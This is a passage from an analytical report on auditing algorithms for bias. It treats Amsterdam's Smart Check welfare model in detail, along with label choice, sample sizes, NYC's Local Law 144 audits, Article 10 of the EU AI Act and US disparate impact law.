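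The social workers did not simply follow the score, and they had information that the model lacked. With the tool, they also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the estimated reductions in inequality of harm were not statistically significant. The trial supports using this score alongside human judgement, but it does not show that foster placement is an unbiased label.

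### Faults in the second record, and access to it

The independent measure can be biased too. The count of chronic conditions in Obermeyer and colleagues' study depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Black patients in the sample made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients. If that left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap was wider than the measured one. The laboratory results also showed a gap, which strengthens the finding.

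Other cases are less clear. Hospital records miss injured children whose families never take them to hospital. Random tax audits can overlook hidden income, which would distort the comparison if auditors overlooked more of it for one race. Elzayn and colleagues think this matters less for low-income claimants, because earlier research found the inaccuracies were concentrated among the highest earners.

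Researchers also rarely get both a system's scores and a good second record to check them against. Obermeyer and colleagues call their data a rare opportunity because most widely used algorithms are proprietary. Stanford HAI (2023) explains that the tax researchers got access after a 2021 presidential order required federal agencies to assess their effects on racial equity, and that Treasury economists worked with the Stanford team. But IRS rules still limited what the researchers could publish about how the agency selects returns. The child protection trial is part of a research programme co-led by the scientist who developed the tool. Organisations that open their systems to scrutiny may differ from those that refuse, so these cases cannot show how common biased models are.

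When no second record exists, auditors can use a weaker test, proposed in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026). A model passes if it predicts acceptable outcomes, such as a student's grades, significantly better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. Passing is also limited evidence. If an auditor accepts arrest as a reasonable outcome, a model that predicts arrest significantly better than race will pass, even if arrest is a poor measure of offending.

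## Amsterdam's welfare model, from test data to live applications

The city of Amsterdam checked its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before putting it to use, whereas the hospital and tax systems were already in use when researchers first checked them. The city's engineers found and corrected a bias against migrants, and the model then looked fair. But when the city ran it on live applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

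The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model's code and documentation through a public records request. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and sent back totals for each group. Such access is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations yet exist of systems governments actually use.

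### A label that recorded a judgement

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

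Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

The city left gender, nationality and age out of Smart Check, and tried to avoid inputs such as postal codes that could reveal ethnicity. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that bias often comes from a model's use of sensitive information. Smart Check's results differed between groups even without this information.

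The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article produced with Lighthouse and MIT Technology Review. The label, "investigation-worthy", recorded a city employee's judgement that an application had deserved investigation, not proof of fraud. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

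The training data also covered only people who had already attracted suspicion. More than half of these cases had the positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The model had learned to tell justified suspicions from unjustified ones, but the city now wanted to use it to screen everyone.

### Biased against either group

Lighthouse published results for the first version of the model, broken down by citizenship. Converted to 1,000 people in each group, they are:

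| Recorded label and model's decision | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Investigation-worthy, not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Not investigation-worthy, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not investigation-worthy, not flagged | 393 | 226 |

The same results support opposite complaints:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
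| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not investigation-worthy) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to face an investigation than Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

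As in the earlier hiring example, the measures conflict because the groups have different *base rates*, meaning the share of each group with the positive label. The base rates implied by Lighthouse's figures are 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate, the definitions give

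FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR.

This is because the model correctly flags p × TPR of the group, and for each person it flags correctly, it flags FDR / (1 − FDR) people wrongly. Dividing the product of these two quantities by 1 − p gives the wrongly flagged share of those who are not investigation-worthy.

Suppose an improved model had a false discovery rate of 35% and a true positive rate of 50% in both groups. With these base rates, its false positive rate would be 24% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. The model would perform equally well for both groups on the first two measures but very unequally on the false positive rate, which matters most to an innocent applicant.

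Lighthouse slightly overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The formula shows that an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. A perfect model would produce no false positives in either group, although it would still flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

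The base rates are accurate only if the labels are. If caseworkers were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 apparently correct flags were mistakes. Relabelling 33 of them, about 9%, would raise the non-Dutch false discovery rate to the Dutch level and eliminate the gap on the only measure on which Dutch applicants did worse. This assumes that the labels for Dutch applicants were right.

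### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials wanted to spread the harm of groundless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on how efficiently the model found cases.

The false positive share is easier to measure than the false positive rate, an advantage that Lighthouse does not discuss. To calculate the share, the city needed only to investigate the people the model flagged and count everyone in the group. To calculate the rate, it would also have needed to know how many of the unflagged people were investigation-worthy, which is much harder to find out.

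Its weakness is that innocent people in different groups can face different risks of being flagged even when the city's standard is met exactly. With the base rates above, a model that wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who were not investigation-worthy and 34% of the non-Dutch ones. The larger the share of a group that the labels count as investigation-worthy, the higher the risk can be for the rest of the group. In a population where very few applications deserve investigation, the two measures are nearly equal and the problem mostly disappears.

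### A trial without consequences

The city next ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged to check which flags were correct, but their findings did not affect the applicants.

By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

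The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the first model's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, Lighthouse judged the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Rambachan and Roth's theory of bias reversal would predict these opposite directions. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, a model trained only on past investigations would have learned to treat Dutch applicants as safer. The recorded base rates of 47% and 60% are consistent with this explanation, but also with a real difference between the groups or a bias in the labels. Lighthouse does not test which explanation is correct.

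### Reweighting and its side effects

To correct the model, the engineers reweighted the training records. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and the investigation-worthy label. They did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

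Reweighting worked by the city's measure, since the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The model also looked considerably fairer than the caseworkers, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than they were. Reweighting had also done well in several of the experiments with injected bias, but in those the researchers knew what fault they were repairing.

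Other gaps grew. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as one would expect, because the correction reduced wrongful flags in the group where flags were already more reliable. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children. The city had not checked for this gap, which widened too. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found a different side effect in experiments with six kinds of model. The share of positive cases that the models missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups with higher base rates.

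Equal totals for two large groups can also hide unfair treatment of smaller groups within them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials of this before the pilot. He argued that even if reweighting removed the overall gap for migrants, the model could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

The city was confident enough to proceed. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at judging which applications deserved investigation.

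### The live pilot

The city used Smart Check to screen incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse, though the register entry dates the pilot from April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

On live applications, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. For most of the groups that Lighthouse examined, the bias had reversed since the first model's trial. The number of investigations rose, although the city had hoped to reduce it. Applications flagged by the model were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged.

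The accounts disagree about what caseworkers did in the meantime. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no simultaneous results to compare it with. The Algorithm Register describes a procedure between the two, in which an enforcement employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation and other staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged.

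### What could explain the extra investigations

The cut-off is the best explanation for the rise in investigations. Lighthouse thinks the city set it too low, which is an easy mistake when most training cases have a positive label and most live applications do not.

Suppose half the applications in the training data were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application was one of them. If only 7% of live applications are worth investigating, and live applications otherwise resemble those in the training data, the odds for every score fall by a factor of about 13, and a score of 0.56 means a chance of about 9%. A city that kept the old cut-off would be investigating people it had little reason to suspect.

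The 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true figure. The real effect must also have been milder than this calculation suggests, because the pilot's flags were about as reliable as the caseworkers'. Still, the mechanism fits what happened, and the city could have responded by raising the cut-off, which would have reduced wrongful flags overall. The mechanism doesn't obviously explain why the bias changed direction, so Lighthouse treats the two problems separately.

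### What could explain the reversal

A change in the applicants might explain it, but a lower base rate alone would not. The model that wrongly flags 13.7% of both groups does so by flagging 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 34% of the innocent non-Dutch ones. If 93% of the applicants in each group were innocent and nothing else changed, it would wrongly flag 24% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch applicants, so the old gap would return in the same direction as before.

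Something else must have differed for the gap to reverse. For example, the Dutch people who applied in the summer of 2023 might have had more of the features that raised a score. Lighthouse's analysis does not compare the applicants' features in the trial and the pilot, so this explanation is untested.

Subjective labels are another possible explanation. A flag counted as wrongful only if an investigator decided that the application had not warranted it. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, both the model and the caseworkers would appear to make more mistakes when flagging those groups. That could explain why the pilot's results resembled the caseworkers' own record. It would not explain why the trial's results were different, unless investigators judged applications differently once their decisions had consequences. Neither Lighthouse nor the register entry reports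 how often two investigators would agree about the same application.

Chance may also have contributed. Lighthouse released the counts with its code, but its written analysis gives neither the size of each group in the pilot nor a significance test. The pilot total of nearly 1,600 allows only a rough calculation.

How much weight the 22% gap deserves depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women means 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model had no tendency to treat the sexes differently, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 4% of the time.

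Lighthouse calls the nationality gap in the pilot substantial but gives no figure in the text. If 1,100 of the applicants were Dutch, 500 were not, and the model wrongly flagged about 10% overall, the gap would have to exceed roughly three percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The same reversal appeared for Dutch citizenship and for Western nationality, but the second result adds little evidence because those groups largely consist of the same people.

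The written evidence does not establish whether the reversal was due to chance, but it does show that the good result after reweighting was fragile. The model met the city's standard on one set of applications and appeared to miss it on the next, and the city could not explain why.

Lighthouse acknowledges two limits on its work. It had to trust the city's totals, which could in principle have been wrong or even invented, though it saw no sign of this and the totals largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own results. City staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

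### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. The project manager, Paul de Koning, gave the narrower reason that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and that the team was uneasy about continuing to test it on people who could suffer real consequences.

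De Koning and others on the team did not think the results were a reason to abandon Smart Check, and wanted about another year to test and refine it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city instead shelved the project in the autumn of 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, had called in March 2022 for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that did not depend on the results of the bias tests.

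Stopping the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers, whom the city had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city was choosing a biased process while appearing to avoid one. Weeks before the pilot ended, the city executive had made a related argument in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office's general report on algorithms. The executive argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than staff, and agreed with the auditors that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias.

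By mid-2024 the city was planning to look for that bias directly. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from Groot Wassink to the council, described a pilot that would add random checks to the ones prompted by suspicion. The random checks would include people caseworkers had seen no reason to investigate, a group missing from the records the city had used to train Smart Check.

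## How the design of an audit decides what it can find

The design of an audit determines which kinds of harm it can detect. Two auditors can examine the same model honestly and reach different conclusions because one trusts the company's labels while the other collects new ones, or because one looks at every applicant and the other only at those the model accepted.

### Labels, people, measures and groups

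An auditor first has to choose whose answers count as correct. If the labels come from the same people whose decisions trained the model, the audit can miss prejudice the model learned from them, just as using costs as the measure hid the hospital algorithm's bias against Black patients.

An audit can also miss harm to people it leaves out. A lender that audits only its borrowers cannot find the applicants it wrongly refused, and a company that audits last year's applicants may miss harm to groups that have only recently started applying.

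Auditors should choose a measure based on the harm they are trying to detect. An auditor who checks only how often a fraud model's flags are correct can miss that innocent people in one group are investigated far more often than innocent people in others.

Comparisons between broad groups can hide unfairness to smaller groups within them. Suppose a tool screens 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. It selects 60 of the white men, 40 of the white women, 40 of the Black men and 60 of the Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. But the tool selects white women and Black men at two thirds the rate of everyone else.

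The company under audit often supplies the data and can make a model look better without falsifying anything, for example by leaving out a region or a type of job where the results were bad. An auditor who receives only totals is unlikely to notice.

### How many people an audit needs

A well-designed comparison can still miss a large gap if it covers too few people. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of innocent people in one group and 30% in another, and an auditor checks n innocent people from each. By chance, the measured gap will differ somewhat from the true ten points. In 95% of samples, it will be off by no more than about

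1.96 × √[(0.2 × 0.8)/n + (0.3 × 0.7)/n].

The last column of the table gives the chance that the auditor would find a gap large enough to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

| Innocent people checked in each group | 95% margin on the gap | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | 21% |
| 200 | 8 points | 64% |
| 500 | 5 points | 96% |
| 2,000 | 3 points | Almost 100% |

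With 50 people per group, the auditor would miss this gap about four times out of five. A company could then truthfully report that an audit found no significant difference.

These numbers include only the people whom the error could affect. To check whether a hiring tool rejects suitable women, an auditor needs applications from women who are suitable. If a fifth of female applicants are, finding 500 of them takes about 2,500 applications from women. Dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer of them in each group. It also increases the number of comparisons, and with 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50%.

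A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, not the error from wrong labels.

### Fresh labels and trials without consequences

An auditor can get closer to the truth by taking a random sample of cases and asking new assessors to judge them without seeing the original verdict or the model's score. The sample has to include people the model did not flag or select. Otherwise the audit can find people the model wrongly flagged or selected, but not those it missed.

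In the earlier hiring example, the model rejected 750 women, of whom recruiters had called only 30 suitable. Suppose a new panel reads 100 of those 750 applications, drawn at random and with the names removed, and judges 16 of the applicants suitable. That suggests about 120 suitable women among the 750. If the recruiters were right about the 170 suitable women whom the model accepted, its true positive rate for women is about 59%, not the recorded 85%. The range is wide, roughly 49% to 72%, but even the top is well below 85%.

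Every case in the sample needs a new judgement, so finding missed cases takes a lot of work when they are rare. If only 1% of the rejected women were suitable, the panel would have to review 100 applications, on average, to find each one. The new assessors may also share the old ones' prejudices. In welfare or tax, a random check means investigating people whom nobody suspects. When a loan is refused, there is no repayment or default to check.

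An organisation can instead run a model on live cases without acting on the results, as Amsterdam did before its pilot. This tests the model on current applicants without exposing them to its mistakes. But selective labels remain a problem, because an employer that runs a hiring model this way for a year still doesn't learn how the people its recruiters turned away would have performed in the job. Such a trial also takes months, and its result may not last. In Amsterdam, the direction of the bias changed between the trial and the live pilot.

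### Matched applications

In a matched-application experiment, researchers send employers invented applications that are comparable except for one characteristic, such as age. Since the applicants are equally qualified by design, employers who don't discriminate should respond to each group at the same rate.

*The Illusion of Fairness*, a Tulane University study by Sariola, Button and colleagues, used one such experiment to test hiring models. Economists had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 US cities. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Compared with the youngest group, the middle group's rate of callbacks (invitations to interview) was 18% lower and the oldest group's was 35% lower.

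The Tulane researchers combined the two older groups into one. They then applied a common correction, removing older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They trained models on this data to predict callbacks, and each model selected the 16% of test applicants it rated highest.

To score the models, the researchers also made a repaired copy of the test labels. A separate model estimated each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The researchers used these estimates to change some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates were equal.

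The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, in percentage points. A positive number means that, among applicants who should not have had a callback, the model selected younger ones at a higher rate than older ones.

| Corrected model | Employers' decisions as labels | Repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, original data | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| Random forest, about twice as much discrimination in the data | −3.8 | 13.3 |
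| Random forest, Spanish speakers mostly young | −8 | 14.5 |
| Neural network, Spanish speakers mostly young | −11 | 27 |

The corrected models appeared to favour older applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, but favoured younger ones when measured against the repaired labels. For the last two rows, the researchers imitated ordinary hiring records by dropping applicants until 90% of the younger ones but only 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. Both gaps then grew, one further in favour of older applicants and the other further in favour of younger ones.

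Also training the random forest on repaired labels reduced its gap on the original data to 1.7 points. This comparison favors the method because the same procedure repaired both the training labels and the labels used for scoring.

The experiment establishes that the two callback rates should be equal, but identifying which individual decisions were unfair depends on the separate model's estimates. The paper's stated aim is to change the decisions that age influenced most, but the published procedure changes the labels of the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least. This may be a misprint. The hiring models were weak. The uncorrected ones scored 0.58 and 0.59 at predicting callbacks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the applicants were invented, nobody can know how well they would have done the job.

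Sending fictitious job applications to employers is expensive and takes up the time of people who think the applicants are real. An auditor with access to a hiring model can submit thousands of matched pairs of applications at almost no cost. But if the applications in each pair differ only in age, the audit cannot detect harm that comes from other features of real older applicants, such as qualifications that have since been renamed.

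### Looking for a better model when outcomes are missing

An auditor may also want to know whether a fairer model was available, which can matter in a US discrimination case. Selective labels make this hard to establish, because an alternative model may look better only on the people whose outcomes were recorded.

Liu and colleagues proposed a method for this problem in June 2026. They describe each possible model by three numbers: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' selection rates. One model is better than another if it is no worse on any of the three and better on at least one. The models that no other model improves on in this way form the *fairness-accuracy frontier*. An auditor considers every way the missing outcomes could have turned out. If the current model is off the frontier in every case, the researchers can construct a single alternative that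 is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

A simplified example shows how that is possible. A lender's model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. The approved applicants include 100 people from A and 50 from B who all have the same recorded features. The lender has recorded outcomes for 80 of the 100 people from A, of whom 60 defaulted, and for 40 of the 50 from B, of whom 30 defaulted. Even if all those without recorded outcomes repaid, most of these people defaulted in both groups. Refusing all 150 would therefore reduce the number of wrong decisions about them from at least 60 to at most 40 in A, and from at least 30 to at most 20 in B. It would also narrow the gap in approval rates from 10 percentage points to 5.

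If the lender had outcomes for only 40 of the 100 people in A, and 30 of those defaulted, the answer would be unclear. The other 60 might all have repaid, which would make approving everyone in A the better decision.

This version of the method makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing, so it will often be inconclusive. It covers only one pair of measures, the overall error rate and the gap in selection rates, so it cannot look for a model with more equal false positive rates. A second version works with any measure and gives a definite estimate with a formal test, but like the weighting methods for selective labels, it assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded features. The October 2026 draft is preliminary, and the researchers are still developing the software and the first applications to real data.

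### New York City's compulsory audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires one audit design. An employer may not use an automated tool as a leading factor in screening candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

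Requiring combined groups would expose the pattern in the earlier example with 400 applicants, but it also produces very small groups. One of the rule's examples has 168 applicants in 14 combined groups of between 4 and 20 people. Among Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, three of the four men and two of the four women scored above the median, which gives impact ratios of 1.00 and 0.67. One more high-scoring woman would have raised the second ratio to 1.00. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but a group of four out of 168 is just over that limit.

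An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can also miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and half of each group score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 150 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Auditors must normally use *historical data*, meaning records from the tool's actual use. They may use other data, called *test data*, only if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. An employer with enough records therefore cannot submit a matched-application experiment instead, although an auditor could add one, since the required calculations are only a minimum. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city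 has set no requirements for test data and no specific standard of statistical significance.

The historical data may come from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of job. Pooling can hide a gap that exists at every one of them, as in this hypothetical case:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.50 |
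| Employer B | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.93 |

The tool selects women at half the rate of men at both employers. The pooled ratio looks acceptable because most of the women applied to the employer that selects more people. The tool's vendor may arrange an audit that pools the employers' data, and may coordinate the data collection, provided the auditor has no financial stake in the vendor or the employers.

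### What an impact ratio leaves out

The law does not require anyone to check whether a tool picks people who can do the job. In the following hypothetical case, a tool with a perfect impact ratio is useful for judging men and useless for judging women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Selected by the tool | 40 | 40 |
| Selected and suitable | 36 | 16 |
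| Suitable but rejected | 4 | 24 |

The tool does no better with women than choosing at random, and it rejects 60% of the suitable women compared with 10% of the suitable men. The impact ratio is still 1 because the calculation uses only the number of applicants and the number selected. A low ratio also doesn't show that the tool's decisions were wrong. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* made this objection before the city adopted the rule, saying that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group".

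Still, the city's choice has an advantage, because an impact ratio does not need labels. Checking suitability would require them, and they might reflect the prejudice that the audit was meant to find. But the law requires no particular action when the ratio is low, and employers must look to other discrimination laws to decide what to do.

The audits also cover few kinds of discrimination. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. An auditor who followed the rule exactly would not look for the age discrimination in the Tulane data.

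### Checking the checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

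The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as data, methods and the auditors' independence. The 32 companies came from publications that identified employers with published audits, so neither review could detect an employer that used a tool without publishing an audit.

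There may be many such employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because the law applies only to jobs connected with the city and to tools that weigh heavily in a decision.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because it relied mainly on complaints and its complaint line mostly failed when tested. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

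### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data more than the calculation. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to suit the system's purpose, be "sufficiently representative", and contain as few mistakes and gaps as possible. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

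Article 10 also requires developers to manage how they label data and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of a hospital model would have to address the assumption that cost measures medical need, which an impact ratio would not reveal. But the article does not specify a fairness measure, a minimum sample size or an acceptable gap, or explicitly require a second source of labels. A developer could write down a mistaken assumption, believe it and still score the model against the wrong labels. New York's rule is narrow but easy to check, whereas compliance with Article 10 will depend on how regulators interpret words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate".

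The two laws also differ on how an auditor learns who belongs to which group. New York forbids auditors to infer a candidate's race or sex, so candidates who do not disclose this information are left out of the calculation, and the published summary reports only how many there were. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. Developers must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it, which could make an independent audit harder.

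The same amendment postponed Article 10. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring model from before December 2027 without ever having to meet Article 10's standard for test data.

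## What a discrimination claim must prove, and where accuracy comes in

An audit can show that a model selects women less often than men, but that alone does not make the model unlawful. United States law allows two main kinds of discrimination claim. A claimant alleging *disparate treatment* must prove that a decision-maker treated people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. A claimant alleging *disparate impact* challenges a neutral-looking practice for its unequal effects and does not have to prove intent.

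Intent is hard to prove when a model has learned from biased labels. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker must act at least partly because of the effect on a group, and that merely knowing about the effect is not enough. The hypothetical hiring company trained its model on its recruiters' verdicts and left gender out. Its managers may have believed the verdicts were fair. Some of the recruiters may have been prejudiced, but they never saw the application of a woman whom the model rejected last week.

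Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test, and both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

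Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office behind the June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, sets out the test that courts now apply:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
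3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

A claimant who wins this way can get back pay and a court order to change the practice. Compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination.

### Showing the disparity

The first step depends least on labels, because calculating a selection rate doesn't require them. The company's model selects 40% of men and 25% of women, and with 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

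The claimant also has to show what caused the disparity. In *Wards Cove* (1989), nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon company, and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court ruled that those figures were not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice responsible. A woman suing the invented company would have to show that the model caused the disparity, rather than, say, a job advertisement that few qualified women saw. But under the 1991 Act, a court can treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated, which should help a claimant who cannot say which of a model's inputs caused the disparity.

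Labels can still matter here if the employer uses them to decide whom to compare. *Wards Cove* also required courts to look at the qualified population rather than at everyone. Suppose the company argues that only applicants its recruiters called suitable were qualified. The model accepts 85% of both the men and the women in that group, so this comparison shows no disparity. The claimant would have to persuade the court that the recruiters' judgments are part of the dispute and cannot define who was qualified.

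### Accuracy as a business justification

The company would naturally defend the model by citing its accuracy. The model's output matches experienced recruiters' judgments in 88.5% of held-back cases, which seems like good evidence that the model is related to the job.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) recognised that this defence could work well for learned models. A learning algorithm is designed to find whatever predicts the label, so almost any finished model's predictions will correlate with its label. If a court accepts the label as relevant to the job, that correlation completes the defence. They concluded that Title VII would probably permit such a model even when the patterns it found came from past prejudice or flaws in the data.

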